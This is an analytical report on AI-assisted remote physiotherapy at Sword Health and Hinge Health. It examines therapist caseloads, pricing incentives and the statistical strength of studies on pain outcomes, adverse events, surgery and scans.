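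A shortage of therapists gives companies a good reason to use their time more efficiently, but it does not explain why a company would dismiss any. In October 2024, Sword dismissed 13 of its roughly 75 therapists, or about 17%. If the number of patients stayed the same, the average caseload of the remaining therapists would have risen by about 21%. The dismissals suggest that a lack of people to hire was not limiting Sword's therapist numbers that autumn, though they do not show that software had made those therapists unnecessary.

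Labour costs offer a more direct explanation. Sword Health's *Seasonal Women's Health Specialist (Bloom, DPT)* (2026), another job advertisement, offers a therapist $44 to $46 an hour, plus a monthly incentive based on company metrics that the listing does not name. At $45 an hour for a 40-hour week, a 12-week course costs the following in therapist pay:

- $379 per patient at a caseload of 57
- $167 per patient at 129
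- $31 per patient at 700

These amounts leave out benefits, other staff and equipment, and pay in other roles may differ. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) assumed a price of $995 a year per user when it estimated how much therapist-guided programmes could save. At that price, therapist pay would take 38% of revenue at 57 patients per therapist and 3% at 700.

The buyer can gain from this too. PHTI's *Virtual MSK Solutions Assessment Report* (2024) lists lower staff costs among the reasons remote therapy can be cheaper than clinic care. The institute estimated that if a quarter of in-person therapy users with low back pain switched to remote therapy at the $995 price, it would save about $4.4 million a year per million commercially insured people. But if caseloads rise later, the employer saves nothing more unless the price also falls.

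Hinge Health's average selling price stayed about flat in 2025, while its care-team cost per member fell. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, rose from 78% to 83%, which the company credited to its AI tools for the care team. It spent part of the gain on supplying more members with its wearable nerve stimulator. According to Perez, members who receive the device complete about 70% more exercise sessions, which also means more data for a team that is not growing. Sword Health advertises a 74% increase in operational margin alongside its 14-fold claim.

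The way companies charge strengthens this incentive. When an insurer pays a clinic for each visit, each hour a therapist spends with patients brings in money. Kim reports that in 2020 Sword introduced pricing that charges clients only when members' participation exceeds an agreed level. By the end of 2025, Hinge Health had moved about half of its eligible population to engagement-based pricing. Under such contracts, an extra therapist hour earns the company nothing unless it keeps a patient exercising. If an automated reminder works equally well, the company has little financial reason to pay a therapist.

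In September 2024, a month before the dismissals, Sword introduced outcome-based pricing. Clients pay in full only once the programme achieves agreed results, regardless of the number of sessions. Sword's new heart and metabolic programme is also priced this way, with half of a lump sum tied to activation of the programme. Outcome-based pricing gives a company a reason to stop raising caseloads when patients begin to do worse, and is a better safeguard than payment for activity alone.

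The strength of that safeguard depends on the amounts. Suppose a contract pays $995 for each patient who reaches the agreed result and nothing for the others. Moving from 129 patients per therapist to 700 saves about $136 in therapist pay per patient, so the company would be worse off only if the share of patients reaching the result fell by more than about 14 percentage points. If only half the price depended on the result, the share would have to fall by more than about 27 points.

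A company whose results fell that far would probably lose clients, so the real limit is likely to be tighter. Hinge Health kept 97% of its clients in 2025 and has a great deal to lose by disappointing them. But employers judge a programme largely by averages, such as how many people enrol and how much their pain falls. If a therapist misses one patient's spreading weakness, those averages hardly change, so an outcome contract gives the company little financial reason to pay for the time needed to notice it.

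## What happened when one company more than doubled its caseloads?

When Sword's average caseload rose from 57 to 129 patients per therapist, patients' pain improved about as much as before, more of them finished the programme, and treatment-related harm stayed rare. *Applying AI to Safely and Effectively Scale Care*, the article by Areias and colleagues that reported these figures, appears to be the only published comparison of outcomes at different caseloads in an AI-directed programme. It is good evidence that the service as a whole got no worse at relieving the average patient's pain, but much weaker evidence that the higher caseload did no harm, because Sword introduced its recommendation tool at the same time.

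### How the comparison worked

The patients had joined through employer health plans and had been in pain for at least 12 weeks. The 12,103 people in the low-caseload group enrolled between June 2020 and June 2022, before therapists had the tool. The 24,083 in the high-caseload group enrolled between November 2022 and July 2023, when therapists were using it. The authors left out everyone who joined in the five months between, while Sword was piloting the tool.

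Patients rated their average pain over the past week on a scale of 0 to 10 at the start and after their 9th, 18th and 27th sessions. The pain response rate was the share of patients whose pain fell by at least 30%, a common threshold, so someone who started at 5 had to reach 3.5 or lower.

Patients were not randomly assigned to the groups. In the high-caseload group, 87.5% worked full-time, compared with 75.7% in the low-caseload group, and patients were on average a year and a half younger. The researchers corrected for these differences with inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to patients of a kind that is underrepresented in their own group. For example, 997 (34%) of the study's 2,905 part-time workers were in the high-caseload group. If the weights were based on employment alone, each of them would get a weight of 1/0.34, or about 2.9, and each part-time worker in the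 low-caseload group would get 1/0.66, or about 1.5. Each group would then represent the same 2,905 part-time workers.

The weighting adjusted for age, body mass index and employment, but not for how much pain patients had at the start or where it was. It also could not adjust for when patients joined, because nobody in the high-caseload group joined in 2020 or 2021, at the height of the pandemic.

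Areias and colleagues drew both groups from larger studies without comparison groups and planned the caseload analysis afterwards. The registry record for the earlier study, reproduced in trials.co's *Digital Home-based Rehabilitation for Musculoskeletal Disorders*, lists range of motion and disability questionnaires as the primary outcomes and pain as a secondary one. The caseload article makes pain primary and reports neither movement nor disability. This omission matters, since a patient may hurt less simply because she has stopped lifting things. Sword probably has the missing data. According to CenterWatch's *Digital Care Programs for Musculoskeletal Health*, a copy of the later study's record, Sword was also collecting range of motion and condition-specific questionnaires in that study.

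### The results

| Outcome | 57 patients per therapist, no tool | 129 patients per therapist, with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pain response rate | 63% | 64% |
| Completed the programme | 70.1% | 79.9% |
| Sessions per week | 2.06 | 2.09 |
| Contacts started by the therapist, per patient | 17.3 | 25.1 |
| Messages started by the patient | 13.9 | 14.6 |
| Would recommend the programme (0 to 10) | 8.60 | 8.76 |
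| Average fall in anxiety score (scale of 0 to 21) | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Average fall in depression score (scale of 0 to 27) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Treatment-related adverse events | 83 (0.69%) | 140 (0.58%) |

The pain response rates are estimates for everyone who started, including those who left early. A statistical model used the scores patients gave to allow for the missing ones. This works if those who left were doing about as well as similar patients who stayed. If many left because they were still in pain, both rates are too high, but the error is probably larger in the low-caseload group, where 30% left, compared with 20% in the high-caseload group. Even if the published rates held only among patients who finished, and everyone else counted as a failure, the response rate would be 51% at the higher caseload and 44% at the lower one. Dropout is therefore unlikely to have made a worse pain result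 at the higher caseload look better than it was.

The reason more patients finished is less clear. Areias and colleagues suggest that extra contact from therapists may have helped. They also report more dropouts and more exclusions for unrelated medical reasons in the low-caseload group, and think the pandemic may have contributed.

The rise in contact is the most surprising result. If every patient stayed for 12 weeks, a therapist with 57 patients would have started about 82 contacts a week, and one with 129 patients about 270. Patients' own messages would add about 66 a week at the lower caseload and 157 at the higher one. The paper's explanation, that the tool cut administrative work and freed time for patients, may be right, but the main text does not give the number of contacts that were templates or automatic reminders. Contact was also spread more evenly at the higher caseload, where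 the standard deviation was smaller than the average (18.5 against 25.1). At the lower caseload it was larger (21.9 against 17.3). Routine messages to everyone would produce that pattern, as would a tool that helped therapists notice patients they had been neglecting.

The satisfaction scores probably come from a minority of patients. With 36,000 answers, a gap of 0.16 points would normally give a p-value far below the reported 0.021, which suggests that only a few thousand people responded. People who had given up on the programme were presumably less likely to respond.

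The researchers did not ask therapists how the change had affected them. Sword Health quotes one of its therapists, Anna Easterling, on its page about the 14-fold claim. She says AI tools have made her more efficient while leaving her "full autonomy". Because the company chose this testimonial, it is weak evidence of how her colleagues found the work.

### Two changes at once

There are four possible combinations of caseload and tool, and Sword has results for two of them.

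| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| About 57 patients per therapist | 12,103 patients | No group |
| About 129 patients per therapist | No group | 24,083 patients |

Suppose the tool alone would have raised the pain response rate by five points and the higher caseload alone would have lowered it by four. The study would show a gain of one point, as it did. It would show the same gain if neither change had any effect and the difference was due to chance. An employer buying the whole package may not care which explanation is true, but it matters a great deal for the next caseload increase, because a company gets the benefit of introducing a tool once, while any harm from caseload can continue to grow.

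The software on the patient's tablet also changed, from version 1.0 to version 2.4. Sword grew quickly, so many of the therapists may have been different people. The registry records suggest that the later study had somewhat looser entry rules and could admit people with active cancer or new neurological symptoms if a physician had cleared them. The article lists the same exclusions for both groups, so the looser rules may not have affected the comparison. If they did, they would have made the high-caseload group harder to treat.

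Areias and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They list the lack of randomisation, the different periods and the possible use of other treatments, and offer the weighting as a partial remedy. They say that a group with high caseloads and no tool would have helped, but that they could not ethically include one because of concerns about safety and effectiveness.

This is a reasonable defence of leaving that group out, since it would be hard to justify doubling a therapist's patients without giving her any help, just to see whether the patients suffer. But it also implies that a higher caseload may be dangerous in itself, and that patients' safety then depends on the tool working.

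Sword could have tested the other missing combination without putting anyone at obvious risk, by giving the tool to therapists who still had 57 patients each. That would have separated the tool's effect from the effect of the caseload. Sword could also have introduced the tool to some therapists before others and compared the two groups over the same months.

Monthly caseloads varied widely within each period, so further analysis of the existing data could show whether patients who joined in crowded months did worse than those who joined in quiet ones. Comparing months within the later period, when the tool was always in place, would come closer to isolating the effect of caseload, though busy months may differ in other ways.

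### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Areias and colleagues expected that outcomes "would not be significantly different" between the groups, and for pain that is what they found (p = 0.399). A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the groups were really the same. A high one means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a harmful difference. For example, a study with 20 patients would nearly always find no significant difference unless the harm was very large.

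A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the other side. It starts from the assumption that the new arrangement is worse by at least some margin, and the researchers have to rule that out. They choose the margin, Δ, before they see the results, according to how much loss would be acceptable. For an outcome such as pain response, where higher is better, they can claim non-inferiority only if:

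lower end of the confidence interval for (new − old) > −Δ

In *Artificial intelligence in rehabilitation*, Abdalla, El Arab and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to the wider field. They do not accept a claim of non-inferiority from a study with no margin set in advance and no test of the confidence interval against it. Sword's study does not meet this standard. Its sample size calculation was for a non-inferiority test, which needed 2,702 patients, but the article states no margin and reports tests of difference.

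For pain, they could probably have made the stronger claim. After the 20% dropout they allowed for, their planned sample would suit a margin of about five percentage points if the response rate was near 63%. Their published confidence intervals for the two groups imply that the high-caseload group did somewhere between one point worse and three points better, which is well within that margin.

However, patients who share a therapist are not fully independent, because a good or careless therapist affects all of them. Judging by the number of patients and the caseloads, each therapist treated several hundred people in the study. If therapists accounted for even 1% of the variation in outcomes, the interval would be more than twice as wide and extend to nearly four points worse. It is unclear from the article's main text whether the authors allowed for this. The pain result would still hold,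 but only narrowly.

### What the adverse-event figures can rule out

Areias and colleagues give a p-value of 0.231 for treatment-related adverse events but no confidence interval for the gap. The counts are enough to calculate one:

- Difference: 140/24,083 − 83/12,103 = −0.10 percentage points
- Standard error: √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = 0.09 points
- 95% confidence interval: −0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.09 = −0.28 to +0.07 points

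Here p₁ and p₂ are the two event rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients. The data are consistent with anything from 28 fewer to 7 more events per 10,000 patients at the higher caseload. The upper end of that range is a relative increase of about 11%. The calculation assumes that each event happened to a different patient and ignores the fact that patients shared therapists, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider. Even so, a large rise in recorded treatment-related harm is unlikely.

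The study's count of treatment-related adverse events probably leaves out harm from missed red flags. Of the 2,186 adverse events recorded, the authors classed 1,963 as related to the patient's condition, such as surgery, or to neither the condition nor the treatment, such as the onset of cancer. Harm from a missed red flag would probably be among those 1,963. Suppose the clerk's dragging foot came from a compressed nerve, and she later needed an operation. The operation could count as condition-related, even if a less busy therapist would have asked about her foot weeks earlier. The main text does not divide these events between the two caseload groups, so it lacks the most direct comparison for judging whether busier therapists miss more.

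Very rare failures would be hard to detect even with that comparison. If therapists with 57 patients missed a serious disease in one patient in 10,000, and therapists with 129 patients missed it twice as often, the expected counts would be about one missed case in the low-caseload group and five in the other. Chance alone could easily produce those numbers. The counts also depend on patients reporting problems, and some don't.

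### The depression result

Depression is the only outcome on which the high-caseload group may have done worse. Among patients who had at least mild symptoms at the start, scores fell by an average of 4.7 points at the lower caseload and 4.0 at the higher one, about 15% less. Anxiety scores fell by almost the same amount in both groups.

The paper calls the depression gap "a very small effect size of −0.30", but its methods section counts 0.2 as small, so −0.30 is small rather than very small. Dividing the 0.7-point gap by the spread of scores at the start gives only about 0.17, which would be very small. The −0.30 must be based on a narrower measure of spread.

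The p-value of 0.187 is harder to understand. The article's confidence intervals for improvement are 4.3 to 5.1 points at the lower caseload and 3.7 to 4.3 at the higher one, which imply a gap of between 0.2 and 1.2 points that would be statistically significant. But the article gives the difference between the groups as −0.03, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.01, and this cannot be the same gap in points. It may be a difference in the rate of change per session, since 0.03 points over 27 sessions comes to 0.8. The interval would then run from a 0.3-point advantage for the higher-caseload group to a 1.9-point advantage for the lower-caseload group. Neither reading supports the abstract's claim of "equivalent recoveries" in mental health.

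This gap does not show that higher caseloads worsen depression. People who joined in 2020 or 2021 may have felt low partly because of the pandemic and recovered as restrictions ended, whatever their therapist did. A difference of 0.7 on a 27-point scale would also be hard for any one patient to notice. Still, the gap is a reason to study depression again at higher caseloads.

The paper may also have mislabelled the groups in places. The text gives average starting pain as 4.84 in the high-caseload group and 4.73 in the low-caseload group, but the table reverses these figures. A footnote to the table also seems to swap the groups. It lists 8,347 people with raised anxiety as 34.7% of the low-caseload group, but 8,347 is 34.7% of 24,083, the size of the high-caseload group. The difference in pain is too small to matter much, but if the depression scores were also swapped, the group that appears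 to have done worse actually did better. Other researchers could check this, as the authors offer the data on request.

### From 129 patients to 700

The 700 patients per therapist that Sword reportedly aimed for is more than five times the highest average tested.

Results at caseloads of 57 and 129 patients are a poor guide to what happens at higher caseloads, because therapists may have had time to spare at both. Suppose a proper review takes five minutes per session and patients do 2.09 sessions a week. Reviews would fill about 25% of a 40-hour week at 57 patients and 56% at 129. At 230 patients they would fill the whole week, leaving no time for calls or messages. Even if a study found no difference between 57 and 129 patients, care could deteriorate quickly at caseloads not far above 129. Better software could raise the caseload at which this happens, but researchers would need to measure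 by how much.

The study also tested more cautious supervision than some companies use now. Enrolment ended in July 2023, when every change still needed prior approval, and the study did not test conversational assistants. (In the 2019 registry record, "Phoenix" is Sword's exercise device, not the assistant that now has that name.) The study therefore did not test what happens when a company both raises caseloads and drops prior approval for some decisions.

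The patients were also fairly easy to reach and treat remotely. Most had jobs, nearly two-thirds of those who reported their education level had a degree, and fewer than one in five were over 60. Areias and colleagues call for research in other populations.

Sword Health has been less careful about these limits. In a press release, *AI and Clinical Care Study* (2024), it said the article had confirmed that its model "can safely and effectively scale clinicians while maintaining patient outcomes". Costa, the article's last-named author, lists "operational capacity" among the outcomes in *Scaling MSK care safely with AI*, a page on Sword's website, although the article leaves time savings to future research. Her page gives neither caseload, so a prospective client who reads only that page will not learn that the evidence stops at an average of 129.

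### Has anyone repeated it?

Sword Health appears to have published nothing further on caseloads. Its *Publicações Científicas*, a list of 56 peer-reviewed articles up to February 2026, has no later title on the subject. The newer articles cover topics such as costs, pelvic health and predicting who will respond to treatment. There also seems to be no independent replication or detailed published critique.

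Recent research on AI in rehabilitation has rarely examined caseloads. Abdalla and colleagues analysed 32 reviews and charted outcomes including function, safety, fairness and cost, but not the number of patients per therapist. *AI based rehabilitation* (Branco, Graça and colleagues, 2026) reports a Portuguese pilot in which 145 patients used an AI-based home programme and their pain fell by about 40% on average. The pilot had no control group, and the researchers write that its design does not allow robust conclusions about comparative effectiveness. Sword's study did have a comparison group, but its claim about caseloads needs similar caution.

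Home exercise programmes can be studied with a stricter design. *Digital Physiotherapeutic Ankle-Specific Training System for Patients With Chronic Ankle Instability* describes a randomised non-inferiority trial in China that compared 12 weeks of digital home training with face-to-face physiotherapy after ankle surgery. The trial did not vary caseloads, but a company could similarly randomise therapists to different caseloads, starting within the range it already considers safe.

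Sword may be able to study the effects of higher caseloads without a new trial. Its later study was still enrolling in December 2024, with a target of 300,000 participants and an end date in 2032, according to CenterWatch. If the company also recorded caseloads each month, it could already compare pain, function and all adverse events among patients whose therapists had caseloads of 130, 300 or 700.

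## How well do patients recover, and how much does therapist contact matter?

Over two or three months, patients with common back and knee pain seem to recover about as well in remote programmes with a therapist as they do in a clinic. This evidence comes from other research, because the caseload study compared Sword patients only with other Sword patients. How much the therapist contributes is far less certain, because most studies compare whole services that differ in many ways besides therapist contact.

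### Sword's programme against in-person therapy

Cui, Janela and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 140 adults with chronic low back pain to eight weeks of either Sword's programme or in-person physical therapy (*Randomized-controlled trial assessing a digital care program versus conventional physiotherapy*). Cui, the principal investigator, works at Emory University in Atlanta, where the patients had gone for treatment. Her co-authors include Sword's founder and several Sword researchers.

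Patients in both groups were scheduled for eight hours of treatment. Sword patients were to do 24 sessions of 20 minutes on a tablet, and clinic patients 16 sessions of 30 minutes with a therapist, who could also use massage and electrical stimulation. The main outcome was the Oswestry Disability Index, a questionnaire about how much back pain limits daily life, scored from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst.

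| Outcome | Sword's programme (70 patients) | In-person therapy (70 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disability (0 to 100), start and end | 24.8 → 17.9 | 25.3 → 19.0 |
| Pain (0 to 10), start and end | 5.4 → 3.6 | 5.5 → 3.4 |
| Anxiety (0 to 21), start and end | 3.8 → 2.5 | 4.2 → 2.5 |
| Depression (0 to 27), start and end | 4.1 → 3.2 | 4.7 → 2.5 |
| Would recommend the treatment (0 to 10) | 8.4 | 8.4 |
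| Dropped out | 11 (15.7%) | 24 (34.3%) |

Disability scores fell by 0.55 points more in Sword patients than in clinic patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.42 points in Sword's favour to 5.81 points in the clinic's favour. Cui and colleagues considered a 10-point difference clinically meaningful, and both ends of the interval fall short of that.

But 10 points is a generous limit. The clinic patients improved by only 6.35, so a programme whose patients did not improve at all would also have fallen within it. At the unfavourable end of the interval, Sword's patients would have missed nearly all of the clinic patients' gain. That is unlikely, since the best estimate of the difference is close to zero, but a trial of 140 people cannot rule out a moderate disadvantage. As in the caseload study, the researchers report tests of difference but no test against a margin set in advance.

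The trial also had no untreated group, so it cannot show how much of either improvement would have happened anyway.

Depression scores fell by 2.2 points in the clinic group and 0.9 in the Sword group. The difference may be due to chance (p = 0.095), and most patients had few symptoms at the start. But depression was also the only outcome on which Sword's high-caseload patients may have done worse, so it is worth measuring in any later trial of reduced contact.

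Some of the gap in dropout probably reflects a real advantage of remote care, because patients did not have to travel during a pandemic. But the two groups also had different rules for counting dropouts. A Sword patient counted as a dropout after 28 days without a session, while a clinic patient counted as one after missing four scheduled sessions in a row, which takes only two weeks at two sessions a week. A patient who stopped for three weeks and then returned could therefore count as a dropout in the clinic group but not in the Sword group.

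The comparison between the groups also depends on how dropouts are counted. Among patients who finished, 40% of the Sword group and 42% of the clinic group improved by at least 10 points or 30%. If everyone who did not finish is counted as a failure, the shares are 33% for Sword and 27% for the clinic.

The trial was a fairly demanding test for Sword. The in-person therapy was more intensive than American clinics usually provide, and the therapists giving it had 12 years' experience on average. The trial also included patients with pain radiating from a spinal nerve, who made up nearly a third of participants and ended with scores similar to everyone else's.

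However, a physician at the clinic screened every patient in person and followed them until the end of the study. The trial is therefore good evidence about home exercise under remote supervision after a doctor has seen the patient, but it does not test Sword's usual online intake. The therapists supervising the Sword group were also experienced, with an average of 13 years in practice.

### Fewer operations and scans

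Employers buy these programmes partly because they hope to pay for fewer operations. *Digital Versus In-Person Physical Therapy in Adults With Musculoskeletal Conditions* (Domingues, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) used insurance claims to compare 2,095 Sword patients with 2,095 people who could have used Sword but went to a clinic for physical therapy. Sword's founder and members of its clinical research department co-wrote the paper. Within a year, 5.5% of the Sword patients had surgery on the spine or a joint, compared with 13.2% of the clinic patients.

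The difference was largest for knee surgery, at 9.7% against 29.5%. The article reports this as a risk ratio of 0.26, but the counts give 0.33. The published figure appears to be an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when an event is this common. The ratios for other body parts have the same problem, but the overall ratio of 0.42 is correct.

These patients chose their own treatment. The researchers matched them on age, sex, region, site and duration of pain, earlier therapy and scans, other illnesses and past spending, but claims do not show how worn a knee is, what a scan found or whether the patient has already decided on an operation. A surgeon may send a patient to a clinic for therapy shortly before a knee replacement, and that patient has little reason to start a 12-week programme on a tablet. Nearly three in ten of the clinic's knee patients had surgery within a year, which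 suggests that some were already going to have it.

Domingues and colleagues estimated how strong such a hidden difference would have to be. Their measure, the E-value, starts from the inverse of the risk ratio, here r = 1/0.42 = 2.38:

E = r + √(r(r − 1)) = 4.19

An unmeasured factor could explain the whole difference only if, after accounting for the matched characteristics, it were linked to both the choice of treatment and the chance of surgery by risk ratios of at least 4.19 each. Most patient characteristics have weaker links than that, but a firm plan to have surgery might be strong enough. Cui and colleagues describe a patient's intention to have surgery as one of the strongest predictors of having it.

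The researchers also compared the groups' use of cataract surgery and colonoscopy, which joint care should not affect, and found no significant difference. This makes it less likely that the groups differed in their general use of medical care, though they may still have differed in how likely they were to want a new knee.

Domingues and colleagues also report 82% fewer "low-value" operations, meaning those with little expected benefit (13 against 74). For several procedures, including knee and hip replacement for osteoarthritis, an operation counted as low-value only if the patient had had no physical therapy in the previous six months. Sword patients did a median of 14 therapy sessions over the year, and clinic patients did 6. Patients who keep exercising for longer will have fewer operations that meet this definition, even if they have just as many operations overall, so the result partly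 reflects how long patients kept exercising.

According to the article, the programme prevents one operation for every 13 patients who use it. That holds only if the programme caused the whole difference, and the article acknowledges elsewhere that the study design does not allow causal conclusions. The study also cannot show whether patients avoided surgery or put it off for more than a year.

*Real-World Effect of a Digitally Delivered Conservative Musculoskeletal Care Program*, a study of Hinge Health's back programme, gives a reason to take delay seriously. It compared spinal scans among 2,165 participants with those among 2,165 matched patients who saw a physical therapist in person. Two of its three authors work for Hinge Health and own equity in it. The participants joined between January and October 2020, and all had employer or other commercial insurance.

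| Time since starting | Hinge Health patients who had a spinal scan | In-person patients who had a spinal scan |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| 3 months | 4.1% | 10.0% |
| 6 months | 7.4% | 13.5% |
| 12 months | 14.2% | 18.2% |

The share of patients who had had a scan was about six percentage points lower with Hinge Health than with in-person care after three months, and four points lower after a year. In the second half of the year, 6.8% of Hinge Health patients had their first scan of the study, compared with 4.7% of in-person patients. The programme may therefore have prevented some scans and postponed others.

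The early gap also depends on how the study defined its starting point. The in-person patients had all seen a therapist about their back that month, a visit at which a clinician might naturally suggest a scan, while the Hinge Health patients had opened an app. The researchers excluded anyone who had also visited a doctor about back pain that month, which reduced this problem but could not remove it.

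Fewer scans can be good for patients. Many people with no serious disease have worn discs visible on a scan, and finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. But the claims do not show which scans were necessary, and the researchers could not link the claims to pain scores. If a patient needed a scan and did not get one, that would still have improved the programme's result.

### Other conditions and longer follow-up

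Knee osteoarthritis has been studied more than most conditions. *Effectiveness of digital physiotherapy interventions in patients with knee osteoarthritis* (2025) reviewed 24 randomised trials with 3,398 patients and concluded that digital therapy relieved pain at least as well as conventional therapy or printed exercises. The reviewers did not combine the trials into a single estimate because the results varied too much. Nine trials of video or app-based therapy found an advantage for the digital group, but the three most recent found no significant difference from conventional therapy. Four trials of telephone or text-message programmes found no added benefit.

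For heel pain, *Home-Based Digital Exercise Versus Hospital Physiotherapy for Plantar Fasciitis* (2026) used a preset non-inferiority margin of 1.3 points on a 10-point pain scale. After three months, app users had 0.63 points less pain than hospital patients (interval 0.35 to 0.92). By 12 months the difference had largely disappeared. The 384 patients were not randomised, and the two groups still differed substantially after matching, so the small early advantage may be due to which patients chose the app.

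Studies with longer follow-up tend to have weaker comparison groups. *Long-Term Clinical Outcomes of a Remote Digital Musculoskeletal Program* (2022) found that after a year, participants had nearly twice the odds of a meaningful reduction in pain as people who enrolled but never did a session. People who never start may be busier, less motivated or in worse health than those who take part. Only 460 of the 867 people completed the one-year assessment, and those who felt better may have been more willing to answer.

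Studies with no comparison group are easier to misread, particularly for recent injuries. Costa, Janela and colleagues (2022), in *Telerehabilitation of acute musculoskeletal multi-disorders*, followed 343 Sword patients who had been in pain for less than 12 weeks. Among those who finished, average pain fell by 64%. This was a much larger fall than in either group of the chronic back pain trial, but recent pain often fades without treatment. The same article cites a finding that about 31% of people with low back pain do not fully recover within six months, which means most do.

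### The Peterson assessment

The most useful independent judgement on these services comes from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which is funded entirely by a foundation. For its June 2024 assessment, the institute screened over 2,000 pieces of evidence and analysed 48 articles. Five of the companies had submitted studies and data, and much of the evidence was therefore not independent.

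The institute concluded that therapist-guided services, including Sword and Hinge Health, improved pain and function about as much as in-person therapy. It rated apps alone lower because, although they improved pain, there was no evidence that they restored function as well as clinic care. It considered them unlikely to replace clinic care but thought they might suit patients with milder problems if priced appropriately. Clinically, it rated clinic care with added remote monitoring highest, which produced better results than clinic care alone in a small number of studies.

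PHTI rated the certainty of the evidence as "lower" for the first two categories. According to its summary table, apps do not improve function, but according to the text, they can improve it compared with no physical therapy. PHTI repeated the more favourable version when it announced the findings. The two statements are consistent only if the table compares apps with treatment in a clinic.

The ratings rise with the therapist's involvement, but therapists may not explain the difference, because the categories contain different companies with different exercises and patients. The app category had only two companies. If guided programmes have more and larger studies of function, they will also look better even when an app works equally well. The American Physical Therapy Association, which represents the profession, welcomed the report and emphasised services "guided by PTs".

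By contrast, app users did better than physical therapy patients in *The Effect of an App-Based Home Exercise Program on Self-reported Pain Intensity* (2022), which assigned 108 adults with back pain to a stand-alone app and 105 to physical therapy. After 12 weeks, the app users averaged 2.44 points less pain on a 10-point scale, a large difference. The app prescribed four exercises every day, while the therapy group had 6 to 12 sessions in total, so frequent exercise may explain the result. A therapist could have prescribed the same daily exercises, so the trial does not show that patients do better without one.

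The institute's assessment also predates Hinge Health's Robin assistant and the 2025 studies of surgery and scans. A service that qualified as therapist-guided in 2024 may now involve its therapists much less, and its old rating would not reflect that.

### The same programme with and without a person

Researchers can isolate what a therapist adds by giving everyone the same programme and randomly assigning some of them to also see a therapist. *Usability and Acceptability of an App-Based Approach to Treat Low Back Pain* (Kaczorowski, Trompeter and colleagues, 2025) reports a German trial that did this. Over six weeks, 32 patients used only an exercise app called NOLA, and another 32 used it alongside in-person therapy. The therapists had training in the app and could explain and supervise its exercises. A third group had therapy without the app.

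Dropout was 44% with the app alone and 38% in each of the other groups. The article covers patients' opinions and use of the app, and leaves the effect on pain to the trial's main analysis. It can therefore show only whether a therapist kept people in the programme, and it had too few patients to show this with much confidence. The counts are compatible with anything from a therapist reducing dropout by 30 percentage points to increasing it by 18. The researchers would have needed nearly 1,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a true difference of six points.

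Patients can miss seeing a therapist even when they recover just as well without one. Of the 18 patients who finished with the app alone, 11 said they disliked the lack of physical contact in remote care, compared with 6 of the 20 who also saw a therapist. Only 5 of the 38 thought remote care was as satisfying as talking to a therapist in person, but most found it convenient, and 32 considered it an adequate addition to usual care.

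These answers come only from people who finished. Patients who most wanted a therapist may have left, which would make the app look more acceptable than it was. But the patients who left started with less pain than those who stayed (3.0 versus 3.9), so some may have needed treatment less.

A much larger trial varied the amount of human support in psychological treatment. The review *Telemedicine for chronic pain management in rural populations* describes this trial, which DeBar and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025. More than 2,000 people with severe chronic musculoskeletal pain took part in four American health systems. One group had eight sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with a health coach by phone or video, another worked through eight sessions alone online, and a third had usual care. Pain improved more in both treatment groups than in the usual-care group.

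An online programme without human support can therefore help people with serious pain. But the human support in this trial came from a coach who taught people to cope with pain. Exercise is different because somebody has to decide how much load a painful joint can take.

Part of a therapist's value may lie in the therapeutic alliance, which is the trust between a patient and a therapist who agree on goals. Cui and colleagues note that a good alliance is associated with better outcomes and that frequent communication helps to build one. The association is weak evidence that the alliance improves recovery, because patients may like their therapist more when they are getting better. In their own trial, both groups were equally willing to recommend their treatment, but that measures satisfaction with a service rather than trust in the therapist.

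Trials that measure average pain will miss most of the value of catching a rare red flag, because so few patients have one that catching it barely changes the average. Outcome-based contracts miss it for the same reason.

### How much therapist time did the patients get?

Remote physical therapy can involve very different amounts of therapist contact. Amazon's primary care company, One Medical, offers 45-minute video visits with the same therapist each time. Stewart, Bravata and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical and Economic Outcomes Associated With Musculoskeletal Care*, report that 1,563 One Medical patients needed an average of 5.4 visits, compared with 6.5 for similar patients in a national database. All five authors list One Medical as an affiliation.

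| Treatment | Live contact with a therapist, per patient | Approximate live time |
|---|---|---|
| In-person group in the trial by Cui and colleagues | 12.4 sessions | 386 minutes |
| One Medical video therapy | 5.4 visits | 243 minutes |
| German therapy with the NOLA app | 6 to 12 visits | 120 to 240 minutes |
| Sword group in the trial by Cui and colleagues | 2.8 video or phone calls | Under an hour, if calls averaged 20 minutes |
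| NOLA app alone | None during treatment | None |

One Medical's results do not show that longer visits produce better recovery. Stewart and colleagues excluded patients who had only one visit or did not complete the final assessment, which removed many of those who gave up. The company's therapists also worked with primary care doctors who could examine patients, prescribe medicines and arrange scans. If patients did better, that support may have helped as much as the therapist's time.

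In the Sword trial, the clinic group spent over six hours with a therapist and the Sword group had fewer than three calls, but the two groups recovered about equally well. Most of the therapist's physical presence therefore seems replaceable for the average patient who has already seen a doctor. Because the clinic patients received hands-on treatment during those hours, the result also suggests that this treatment added little to their average improvement, although the trial did not test it separately.

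Sword patients also had an average of 19 text conversations with their therapist over the eight weeks, and the therapist reviewed their sessions and adjusted their exercises when they were not in contact. The article's main text does not report how long this work took or how many patients each therapist had, so it would be a mistake to conclude that most of the therapist's time is replaceable.

The trial ran from June 2021 to October 2022, and for most of that time Sword therapists had an average caseload of 57, which gives a full-time therapist up to 42 minutes a week for each patient. The clinic patients got about 48 minutes a week, face to face. If the trial's therapists had typical caseloads, the two groups may have received similar amounts of professional attention. The trial would then show that therapists can work well from a distance, but it would provide little evidence about whether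 they can do so at the higher caseloads that came later.

Patients in the surgery study joined Sword later, between July 2023 and February 2024. This was just after the months in which caseloads averaged 129, so their therapists probably had at least that many patients each. Pain improved meaningfully in 64% of patients with a recorded result, the same share as in the earlier study's high-caseload group, though the surgery study used a slightly looser definition that also counted a fall of two points. This is mildly reassuring about average pain relief at the caseloads of early 2024. However, Domingues and colleagues do not report those caseloads, so their results cannot show how much higher caseloads could safely go.

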